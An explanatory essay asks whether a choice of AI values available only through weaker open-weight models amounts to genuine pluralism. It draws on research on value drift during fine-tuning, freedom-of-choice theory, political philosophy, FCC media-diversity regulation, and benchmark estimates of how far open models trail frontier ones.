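# Does a Choice of AI Values Found Only in Weaker Open Models Count as Pluralism?

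## Open models, frontier models and the values they carry

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behavior depends on its weights, or parameters, a list of numbers that runs to billions in the models most people use. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

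The maker of a closed model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through the maker's app or paid interface. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) gives Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples. It adds that "open-weight" means less than "open-source", because the maker may still withhold the training data and the code.

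Publishing a model's weights gives control of the model to whoever downloads them. A company can monitor how people use a closed model, cut off access, or change what the model will do, but nobody can recall published weights. This alarms people who fear misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards fairly easily. It also lets people who have downloaded a model keep it unchanged, whatever its maker later decides. Anthropic and OpenAI hold that releasing their models would be too dangerous, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zuckerberg lays out Meta's new vision for AI* (2026). Meta had just taken the opposite approach that August with Muse Glimmer, a model that businesses can modify without asking Meta.

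Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and today they are usually closed. The leading open-weight models trail them by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to NDTV's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

Open weights are relevant to a debate about values because people can fine-tune them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. The resulting model is called a derivative. Few organisations have the money and skill to train a strong model from scratch, but a university group or a determined hobbyist can fine-tune one. So people who want a model with their own values will usually start from somebody else's weights.

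### Why a model has values at all

A model's value profile is the pattern of moral, political and cultural priorities that its answers and actions show. A model has one whether or not its developer intended it. If someone asks whether a country should admit more immigrants, the model might say yes, say no, present both sides or refuse to answer, and each response reflects a judgment about how to treat the question.

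Part of the pattern comes from the training text, since a model that predicts internet prose well will reproduce its slant. Part comes from people. After the first, huge round of training, developers usually run a shorter one on sample answers for the model to imitate, and often another in which people rate competing answers and the training pushes the model toward the kind they rate highly. The raters' own judgments enter the model this way, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, though often a project manager or client decides which values the raters should favour. Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's "Model Spec" and Anthropic's "constitution" are long published documents of this kind, and both companies use them in training.

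In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's value profile forms during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one copy of a base model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with three billion weights, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. They fine-tuned another copy on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. They asked each copy 550 contested questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and collected five answers to every question. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked a hundred classifications by hand and reported 92% agreement.

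The two copies diverged on immigration, where a typical question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The WildChat copy's average probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the fine-tuning. The Alpaca copy's rose by only 0.01, while its probability of an answer in favour of immigration rose by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that users were talking to in the WildChat conversations, which tended to avoid taking sides. So two models with the same origin lean differently on the same question because they were fine-tuned on different datasets, both of them popular and general-purpose.

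The fine-tuned models did no worse on standard ability tests. This suggests that changing a model's values need not reduce its capability, though these models were small and nobody was pushing them toward a strong ideology. Further training on ordinary rating data changed the models' stances little, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the preferred and rejected answers usually expressing much the same values. When they built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, training on the ratings could shift the models' stances, by an amount that depended on the training method.

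### Inside one model, or across many

People disagree about values, so any single value profile will suit some users better than others. LaCroix (2026) therefore argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the question "is this system aligned?" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and with what trade-offs. Pluralism means trying to serve people whose values differ, whether through a single model or a market of models.

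Most technical research looks inside the model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three kinds of pluralism for "a single model or system":

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)
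- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully reflects a particular perspective or value when a user specifies one.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer about as often as the members of some reference population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey that still uses this division, illustrates it with a city considering expanding its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would set out the positions residents actually hold: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are. If a user said that access for people with limited mobility comes first, a steerable model would follow that priority coherently. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 percent, a distributional model would give the three answers in roughly those shares.

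Current training practice works against pluralism to some degree. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that instruction-tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, makes models harder to steer toward subjective judgments and worse at matching the spread of answers in a population. He also proposes a training method that recovers some of the loss. But no such method would remove the need for someone to decide which answers count as reasonable and which perspectives a user may steer toward, and with a closed model the developer decides.

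If people can choose among models with different values, no single model has to hold everyone's values. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) favours a decentralised ecosystem with many sources of authority over AI, and contrasts it with the usual effort to make one AI represent diverse views. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked when such a market would serve everyone. In their mathematical model, companies with their own interests commit to how their AI will converse, and each user then picks the AI that helps her most. If companies can tailor the AI to each user, and each user's interests are roughly a positively weighted mix of the parts of the companies' interests that concern her, every user does about as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly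 aligned AI.

The "perfectly aligned AI" in that comparison has only the information that all the companies hold in common, so the guarantee is weaker if the companies with the missing values also know less. Collina and colleagues class open-weight models as untailored, meaning that they offer the same behaviour to everyone. With untailored models the result can fail, and the market can settle into an equilibrium in which the AIs tell users almost nothing useful. Collina and colleagues do not model users who fine-tune a model for themselves, which is the possibility advocates of open weights rely on.

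### LeCun and the diverse press

The best-known of those advocates is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records him making the case in March 2024, just after Google's Gemini had drawn ridicule for generating pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. When Fridman asked why he saw open source as the answer, LeCun replied that nobody can build an unbiased system, because "bias is in the eye of the beholder". He said democracies had dealt with the same problem in newspapers by having a free press with many voices. He expected that people would soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, so he argued that AI "has to be diverse for the same reason the press has to be diverse".

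LeCun did not think large companies would supply this diversity on their own. He attributed this to their customers rather than their engineers' politics, because a big company has to avoid offending too many people and so adjusts its product to what its audience will accept. Few organisations can train a base model properly, but he said that "if some of those top systems are open source", any group of citizens, government, charity or firm can fine-tune one for its own language, culture and value system. One of his examples was an Indian project to make Llama 2 speak all 22 of the country's official languages. Fridman objected that left-wing and right-wing voters would each end up with their own model, which might divide them further. LeCun answered that open models could share a minimum set of guardrails, with each community's fine-tuning on top. This addresses dangerous output but largely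 leaves the worry about division unanswered.

LeCun has since left Meta but still makes the same argument. At the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026, he said that people need a wide diversity of AI assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press" (transcript in Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Maddyness reported that he drew the same parallel that year at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He now backs Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions around the world to train one open model together by exchanging parameters while each keeps its own data local. He hopes to see it in production by early 2027, according to *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols 2026).

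In the UN speech, LeCun described the models that individual countries build for themselves as "good, they're not great", and said that in the end "people will just use the best system that's around". He meant both remarks as reasons for countries to pool their efforts, so that an open model might overtake the closed ones. If none does, his 2024 premise that some of the top systems are open will no longer hold, and the diversity he describes will exist only among models that are not the best.

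### The weaker half of the market

Fine-tuning can produce a dissenting value profile, meaning one that differs clearly from the profile most frontier models share. But a fine-tuned model gets most of its ability from the open-weight model it is built on, which trails the frontier. The worry about open models as a source of pluralism is that people who reject the frontier models' shared values must give up some capability to avoid them, while people content with those values give up nothing.

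The comparison with the press leaves open whether it matters that open models are weaker. Few people would say that a country lacks a diverse press because its small newspapers have fewer reporters than its large ones. But people read a newspaper, while they give an assistant work to do, and a weaker assistant makes more mistakes in that work even if they like its opinions.

A hypothetical teacher, who is a religious conservative, uses AI to write lessons, to understand a medical choice she faces in which her faith bears on the options, and to contest a decision by her school, which may well be using AI too. To her, the frontier assistants seem very capable, but their answers to moral questions seem to reflect an outlook she doesn't share. Someone has fine-tuned an open-weight model to reflect her outlook, but it is noticeably less capable.

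On the availability view, pluralism exists whenever a person can obtain a dissenting model, whatever its capability, so she already has it. On the sufficiency view, pluralism exists if dissenting models are good enough for the tasks in which values matter, so her case depends on how well the weaker model handles the lessons, the medical choice and the dispute. On the every-level view, pluralism exists only if she can choose among models with different values at every level of capability, including the frontier.

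## When an available option counts as a real choice

The teacher already has the frontier assistants, so the congenial model's value to her depends on how much a weaker option adds when she has a stronger one. Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a person who can have x is also offered y, which is worse than x in one respect she cares about and better in none. They call y a dominated option. The person will pick x whether or not y is on offer, so it is unclear whether the offer makes her any freer.

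Options that people don't take can matter. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used the example of fasting. Someone who fasts with a full larder may eat as little as someone who has no food, but only the person with the larder has chosen not to eat. Economists' measure of indirect utility leaves this out because it values a menu only by its best option. By that measure, adding an option that a person likes less than her favourite doesn't make her better off. But she would also lose nothing if every option except her favourite vanished, and most people in that position would feel they had lost some freedom. These examples don't settle which untaken options matter or how much.

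Suppose a teacher can choose between frontier assistants and a less capable open model that shares her outlook. For a worksheet on fractions, her outlook makes no difference, so the open model is simply the worse option. For a medical decision that involves her faith, it may not be, because her outlook matters there.

### Counting the options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank menus by freedom alone, setting aside how much anyone likes the items. They proposed three axioms:

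- All menus with a single item offer equal freedom, since none of them offers any choice.
- A menu of two different items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- If someone adds the same new item to two menus, the comparison between the menus stays as it was.

If the ranking is also transitive (when A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C), these axioms allow only a ranking by number of items, even though each axiom looks harmless.

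Four assistants, a, b, c and d, are enough to show how the proof works. The menus {a} and {c} tie because each has one item, and adding b to both means that {a, b} ties with {c, b}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both means that {b, c} ties with {d, c}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and any two pairs tie. Since {a, b} beats {a}, adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}, which ties with every other pair. The same steps work for larger menus, so a menu with more items always offers more freedom, whatever the items are.

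Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive and attributed the problem to the axiom about adding items. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car. If both also gain the use of a red car, the axiom implies that they remain equally free, even though the first can now choose between a train and a car while the second can choose only the colour of the car.

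Applied to AI, the counting rule implies that the teacher gains as much from a renamed copy of an assistant she already uses as from a model that shares her outlook. It also implies that a website with thousands of derivative models offers enormous freedom even if they all give the same answers. The availability view improves on this by requiring at least one option that really dissents, but it also ignores how good that option is.

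In his reply, *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, Sen (1990) objected to the axiom that all single-item menus offer equal freedom. He held that the freedom a menu gives someone depends partly on how she values the options on it. In a 1991 article, he pointed out that the counting rule has an odd result, because three options a person considers bad, awful and gruesome would give her as much freedom as three she considers good, excellent and superb.

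In a footnote to *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) wrote that the extent of a person's freedom seems to depend on how many possibilities are open to her, how hard each one is to realise, and how important each is in her plan of life. He added that possibilities are not separate things that a person can simply count, like apples. By his criteria, one model that can discuss a medical choice in terms of the teacher's faith might matter more than a dozen that differ only in tone.

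If quality counts, it is natural to combine a measure of freedom with a person's preferences, but this is hard to do consistently. In *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* (1998), Nicolas Gravel examined Sen's suggestion that preferences should supplement the freedom criterion. He showed that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person already prefers whichever menu offers more freedom, in which case the freedom criterion adds nothing. The theorem concerns abstract menus, but it gives some reason to doubt that anyone will find a simple rule for weighing capability against choice.

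### Options held in reserve

People often don't know what they will want later, so they have reason to value options they currently rank low. The economist David Kreps worked out the theory in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). The usual example is a diner who books a table days ahead. She now prefers steak to chicken, but she books a restaurant that serves both because she might want chicken that evening.

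Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse, and that items which add nothing to a menu still add nothing when the menu grows. He proved that a person whose preferences meet these conditions acts as if she valued a menu A by the formula

$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

Here s is a situation she might be in, and u_s(x) is the value of option x to her in that situation, weighted by how much the situation counts. In each situation she takes the best option on the menu, and the menu's value is the sum of these options' weighted values across all situations.

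Suppose, using invented numbers, that values play no part in 90% of the teacher's uses of AI. In those uses, a frontier assistant is worth 10 to her and the weaker model that shares her outlook is worth 6. In the other 10%, the frontier assistant's outlook gets in the way, so it is worth only 4, while the weaker model is still worth 6. With the frontier assistant alone, the average value per use is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Adding the weaker model raises this to 9.6. Adding a model that shares her outlook and matches the frontier would raise it to 10. The weaker model therefore gives her a third of the gain that an equally capable one would.

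If the weaker model were worth less than 4 to her in those difficult cases, it would add nothing. She would be better off with the stronger assistant even on questions of faith, and would have to correct for its slant herself. So a dissenting model adds something only if its better fit outweighs its weaker ability in at least one situation, which supports the sufficiency view. The formula also gives value to a model she never opens, provided she might need it one day. A company can change a closed assistant's behaviour overnight, and a downloaded model would then be worth having even if she had no use for it before.

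In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) puts these measures in one framework, according to how much is known about a person's preferences. If nothing is known, the result is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. If the person has one fixed set of preferences, a menu is worth as much as its best item. If several sets of preferences are possible, Foster uses what he calls effective freedom, by which one menu offers at least as much as another if, under each set, it contains something at least as good as anything on the other. His companion paper, *Notes on Effective Freedom*, explains that options nobody picks have no value when a menu is worth only its best item, but are worth as much as any other option under the counting rule.

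By this standard, adding the weaker model to the frontier assistants gives the teacher more effective freedom, as long as she would pick it in some plausible state of mind. A dissenting model as capable as the frontier assistants would give her still more. So the availability view is right that the weaker model adds something, and the every-level view is right that something is missing. A ranking can't show whether the missing part is serious enough to deny that she has a real choice, a question political philosophers have tried to answer.

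### Raz and the adequate range

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous person, someone who is part author of her own life, needs an adequate range of options. He described a man who has fallen into a pit and will live there for the rest of his life. The man has enough food and is not in pain. He has plenty of choices, but all of them are trivial, such as whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his left ear. Raz also described a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. Her choices are momentous, but they are all about staying alive, so she cannot pursue anything else.

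Raz concluded that an adequate range of options includes both large and small decisions, and that the options' variety matters more than their number. Hundreds of identical houses offer no real choice compared with a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. He also thought the range must include several good options, because a choice between good and evil is not enough.

The weaker model does well on this test in one respect, because its different outlook adds variety that another mainstream assistant would not. But the result also depends on what the model can do. If it could handle only small talk, the teacher would have to take her medical choice and her dispute with the school to assistants that don't share her outlook. She would then be a little like the man in the pit, able to choose only in minor matters. If the model could handle those two problems well enough, her options would still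 easily pass Raz's test, even with slightly lower quality.

However, Raz was writing about the options in a whole life, and no particular option is essential to an adequate range. A person can live as a religious conservative without any AI, so on a strict reading the teacher could have an adequate range even if no model shared the teacher's values. Raz's test becomes demanding only if AI becomes so important to work, study and dealings with institutions that doing without it closes off large parts of life.

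In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that the right standard is the range of options that is best for a person, rather than one that is merely adequate, and that both standards are much harder to meet than people usually suppose. By Wall's standard, the gap between the teacher's model and the frontier counts against her range if closing it would make her life go better, even if her model is good. But he also denies that there is a plausible case for giving everyone in a society an adequate or optimal range, so a shortfall does not mean that anyone owes her a better model. Wall also disagrees with Raz about bad options, arguing that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects, which is relevant to derivatives whose values most people would reject.

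### Rawls and the worth of liberty

The teacher is free to use any model she likes, but no strong model suits her. John Rawls drew a similar distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He said that poverty, ignorance and a lack of means reduce the worth of a person's liberty, meaning how useful her rights are to her, without making her less free. For example, a citizen who owns a newspaper and one who can't afford a stamp can have the same freedom of speech, but it is worth more to the newspaper owner.

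On this account, the teacher has the same liberty as a colleague who is happy with the frontier assistants, but it is worth less to the teacher. Rawls wanted society to arrange its basic institutions so that liberty is worth as much as possible to the least advantaged, even if it is worth more to others. So the teacher's disadvantage would be acceptable if every alternative made liberty worth less to the worst-off.

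He made an exception for political liberties such as voting, running for office and influencing public decisions. He thought these must have roughly equal worth for everyone, and called this their fair value. One of his reasons was that political life has limited space, so people with more means can crowd others out. If AI becomes important in campaigning, lobbying or drafting objections to a local plan, the exception would apply there. A weaker model would then be a more serious problem for the teacher as a citizen than as someone planning lessons.

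In a later lecture on the basic liberties, Rawls also explained why he wouldn't extend the exception to every liberty. Some believers regard pilgrimages to distant places as a duty, while others have a faith that costs little to practise. Making religious liberty worth the same to both would mean paying for the pilgrimages, which he thought would divide society. Someone could make a similar argument against the every-level view, since a frontier model costs a great deal to build and it isn't obvious that society owes one to each creed.

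A defender of the every-level view could answer that the pilgrim's burden comes from his own religion, whereas the teacher is at a disadvantage because a few companies chose values for their products that she does not share. This answer fails if the companies are ordinary sellers, whose choices are a matter of taste that nobody has to correct. It is stronger if everybody has to deal with them, because they are then closer to the basic institutions that Rawls had in mind.

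### Okin and the realistic right of exit

Political philosophers have long argued about what groups such as religious communities may demand of their members. One position is that a group may run its own affairs as long as members are free to leave. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) describes this solution as one that "purports to leave the choice" with each member. Chandran Kukathas, the position's best-known defender, held in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that having a lot to lose by leaving makes the decision harder but doesn't take away the freedom to leave.

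In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, Okin (2002) replied that a right to leave does little for people who can't realistically use it. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and learn to put their own wishes last. So the people with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to. A woman who leaves may also lose her family and her religion, when she may only have wanted fairer treatment within the group.

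Kukathas came back to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), where the role of a right of exit depends on the group, the society outside it, and the position of the person who wants to leave. The teacher's case depends on whether she could switch to the congenial model and what she would give up by switching. She would have to know that it exists, install it or find someone who hosts it, and do without whatever the frontier assistants do better. A programmer could set it up in an afternoon, but the people who would find switching hardest are probably also those who rely most on an assistant.

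In one way the teacher is much better off than the women Okin wrote about, because she can take the medical choice to the congenial model and return to the frontier assistant for lesson plans. So the realistic-exit test is fairly easy to pass for tasks she can separate, and much harder when her school or doctor's office has built a particular assistant into everything she has to do there.

### The Diversity Index

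American media regulators have tried to count voices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters and limits how many outlets one company may own. In 2003 it rewrote the limits on owning both newspapers and broadcast stations in the same market. The FCC said the public needs information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", and it built a Diversity Index to find the markets where mergers would threaten that diversity.

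The index adapted a formula from competition law, in which regulators square each company's market share and add up the squares. A market with ten equal companies scores 1,000 and one with five scores 2,000, so a higher score means a more concentrated market. The FCC gave each type of media a weight based on a survey of where people got their news: 33.8% for broadcast television, 24.9% for radio, 20.2% for daily newspapers, and smaller weights for weekly papers and the internet. Within each type, it gave every outlet an equal share. New York had 23 television stations, so each counted for 4.3% of television, regardless of how many people watched it.

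Opponents on both sides challenged the new rules, and a federal appeals court ruled on them in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004). The judges singled out the effect of equal shares in New York, where Dutchess Community College's television station got 4.3% of television's 33.8%, or about 1.5% of the city's total. The New York Times Company's daily newspaper and radio station together got 1.4%. The court wrote that it would have "to abandon both logic and reality" to accept that the college station contributed more to the range of viewpoints. It sent the limits back to the FCC. According to a Congressional Research Service report (2005), the court found the same unjustified assumption of equal contributions in the limits on owning several television or radio stations.

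The FCC had defended equal shares by arguing that current audiences don't predict future ones, and that an outlet can easily change what it broadcasts. The court replied that the FCC had no evidence that outlets actually make such radical changes. Defenders of open models argue similarly that anyone could fine-tune a strong model to any set of values. The court's reply suggests asking how often anyone does this and how good the result is.

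The judges also objected to counting the internet as an independent source of local news, because most local news online came from the websites of newspapers and television stations that the index already counted. Similarly, ten models fine-tuned from one base, or trained on answers from the same frontier assistant, may offer much less variety than ten models developed separately.

The case is limited evidence because the court was judging whether the FCC had reasoned consistently, and the FCC had undermined itself by writing that "not all voices" have the same volume. Chief Judge Anthony Scirica, dissenting in part, wrote that diversity is an elusive concept and that the marketplace of ideas doesn't lend itself to mathematical precision, so the court should have let the rules take effect and left the FCC to adjust them later. The same appeals court faulted the FCC's ownership decisions again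 in later years, but in 2021 the Supreme Court reversed it and accepted a relaxation of the rules as reasonable, as Vile (2021) describes in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project*.

Audience also differs from capability. A small paper may be excellent but unpopular, while the teacher's model is worse at the work itself. If the index had weighted outlets by audience, as the court wanted, an excellent dissenting model that few people use would score close to zero. Whether that is the right result depends on what the diversity is for.

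### Four purposes of pluralism

Scirica's dissent quotes the Supreme Court on the FCC's two aims in spreading out ownership, which were to promote a variety of viewpoints and to prevent "undue concentration of economic power". Either aim can be met without the other, because a single owner could run ten stations with ten different outlooks, and ten owners could all broadcast the same thing. A choice of AI values likewise serves at least four purposes that can be met separately, and the weaker model serves some better than others.

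The purpose closest to the teacher's concerns is to let people act on their own values. Raz, Rawls and Okin are mostly useful here. The test is whether she has a tool that she can realistically use and that is good enough for the tasks where her values make a difference. A weaker model can pass, and it doesn't matter how many other people use it. A sceptic could still object that her convictions leave her with a worse tool. That is true, but people accept many kinds of disadvantage for their convictions, and the size of the disadvantage matters.

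Pluralism can also expose the public to dissent. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need to hear opposing views in their most persuasive form, from those who actually believe them. Exposure depends on how many people a model reaches, so audience share is relevant after all. A dissenting model whose users all agreed with it beforehand exposes nobody to anything new. A weak model may also argue so badly for a position that readers think it has no better arguments. A frontier assistant that presents several views fairly could expose more people to dissent than a derivative that few people open, although Mill would have worried that nobody behind the assistant held the views it reported.

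Pluralism can also serve to check the power of a few developers. The test is then whether those developers could put an outlook out of everyone's reach, by agreement or just by copying each other. Published weights protect strongly against this, even if the model is weak and has few users, because nobody can recall the weights once they are out. But if open models fall further behind, the developers can impose more on their users before those users would prefer an open model, and threats to leave become less credible. The makers of open models may also stop publishing weights.

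Finally, pluralism can protect against shared error. If every model came from the same few companies and similar data, they might all be wrong about the same thing without anyone noticing. The protection depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on some set of yes-or-no questions a frontier assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a weaker model 15% of the time, with no connection between their mistakes. Out of 100 questions, the frontier assistant is wrong on 5, and the weaker model disagrees with it on about 4 of those. The weaker model also raises about 14 false alarms, so somebody has to check 18 or 19 disagreements to find those 4 errors. That is worth doing if the errors are serious. If the weaker model is still wrong 15% of the time but repeats four-fifths of the frontier assistant's mistakes, it catches only 1 of the 5 and raises 11 false alarms.

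Weaker models can therefore be useful as a check if they are independent, but many derivatives may not be. The neutral answers on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues found probably came from GPT-3.5, through the conversations in the fine-tuning data, and blind spots could spread the same way. Moral questions also have no answer key, so a disagreement between two models can show that a question is open but not which model is wrong.

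## How far behind the open models are

How well the weaker model would serve the teacher depends partly on how much weaker it is. People usually measure the gap in months. A model six months behind can do roughly what the best closed models could do six months ago. Published figures for open-weight models range from one month to eighteen. Some of that spread reflects real change in the gap over the years, but much of it comes from choices about what to test and which date to count from.

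### Three months, four months and eight points

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses a statistical fit to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) a score of 150.

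In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For the first five months of 2026, it found an average gap of four months and 8 points. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first averages cover almost three years and the second only five months.

The two 2026 figures, 8 points and four months, don't seem to fit together. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 136 in September 2024 and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, so the frontier rose 23 points in about 19 months, or 14 to 15 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes six and a half to seven months, not four.

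Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the latest date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since then. Epoch tests significance by resampling the benchmark results many times, randomly repeating some and leaving out others, and recomputing the index each time. If the open model scores higher than an older frontier model in at least 5% of these reruns, it counts as having caught up, even if it is probably worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

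Both rules are defensible. The 5% rule gives the point at which the evidence no longer clearly separates two models. Someone choosing an assistant wants to know when the open model is as good, so six months is the better figure for them.

Individual scores are also less reliable than their decimals suggest. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the 2026 one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stayed at 130 and 150. The revision equals nearly five months of frontier progress, which is more than the average lag.

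### Lag at release and the wait for a fixed level

Lag can be measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is how old the equivalent frontier model is when a new open model comes out. The other is how long people had to wait for an open model that could match a particular closed one. A few rows from Epoch AI's table show how much the two can differ.

| Release date | Model | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
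| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Closed | 150.2 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | 153.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open weights | 148.2 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Open weights | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Closed | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model in the table to reach 150, and it arrived 256 days after GPT-5. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had come within a tenth of a point of 150 two weeks earlier, though the table doesn't record whether its weights are open. By the lenient 5% rule, Kimi K2.5 had probably caught up with GPT-5 in January.

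Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier when it came out, though, not eight. The best closed models had stayed at about 150 from August until 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the new open model was as good as the best closed model of mid-November. The eight-month figure includes the three months in which the best closed models barely improved.

The lag also grows after an open model is released. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6, and no open model in the table had beaten Kimi K2.6 by 28 May, when the analysis ends. On that date, Kimi K2.6 was level with the frontier of more than six months earlier.

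The wait matters most to someone who has seen a closed model do something useful and wants a model with other values to do it too. If a frontier assistant first became good enough for the teacher's medical question in August 2025, she had to wait until April 2026 for an open model at that level. Nobody can yet measure how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. Averages of past waits leave out those that haven't ended, some of which may turn out to be long.

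The size of the gap also depends on which closed model it is measured from. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. They treat it as the start of an era of reliable "agentic" models, which can work through long tasks on a computer. On the benchmarks they chose, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, slightly below GPT-5, which came out three and a half months earlier. The gap Kimi K2.6 closed is therefore 4.8 months if measured from Opus 4.5 and more than eight if measured from GPT-5, and both figures are correct.

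Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and argue that open developers took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. In the second era, which began with o1-preview, open developers took eight and a half months. The paper attributes the pattern to imitation, with other labs working out how each advance was made. Three eras make a short series, though, and where each begins is a matter of judgment. In the third era, an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

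### Different tests, different lags

The lag varies even more on single benchmarks. *Open and Closed* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, found that open developers took 18 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4 on a broad test of knowledge, but at most seven months to match its successor, GPT-4o, on any of the older tests. In early 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of real programming problems within a month.

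Some of these results probably overstate how quickly open models caught up. Many benchmark questions are public, and a developer can train on them, by accident or on purpose, or on tasks that closely resemble them. RedMonk lists this among its caveats and adds that developers usually report their own scores. Epoch AI notes that its own four-month estimate may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks whose questions are kept private, and because closed labs sometimes hold back their best models, which then never enter the index.

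Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their composite of benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software Anthropic has built around Fable, but largely to benchmarks being an imperfect measure of real work.

Open models lag further behind in cybersecurity than on the general index. Governments worry about misuse in this area, so several institutions run their own tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running summary of its research, the best open model on a cyber version of the ECI in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. It performed about as well as a closed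 model from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cyber at its release, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

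The AISI result suggests that an open model may fall further behind as the task gets longer, though it covers only one model in one field. The longer lag also appears outside hacking. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, open models trailed by about seven months.

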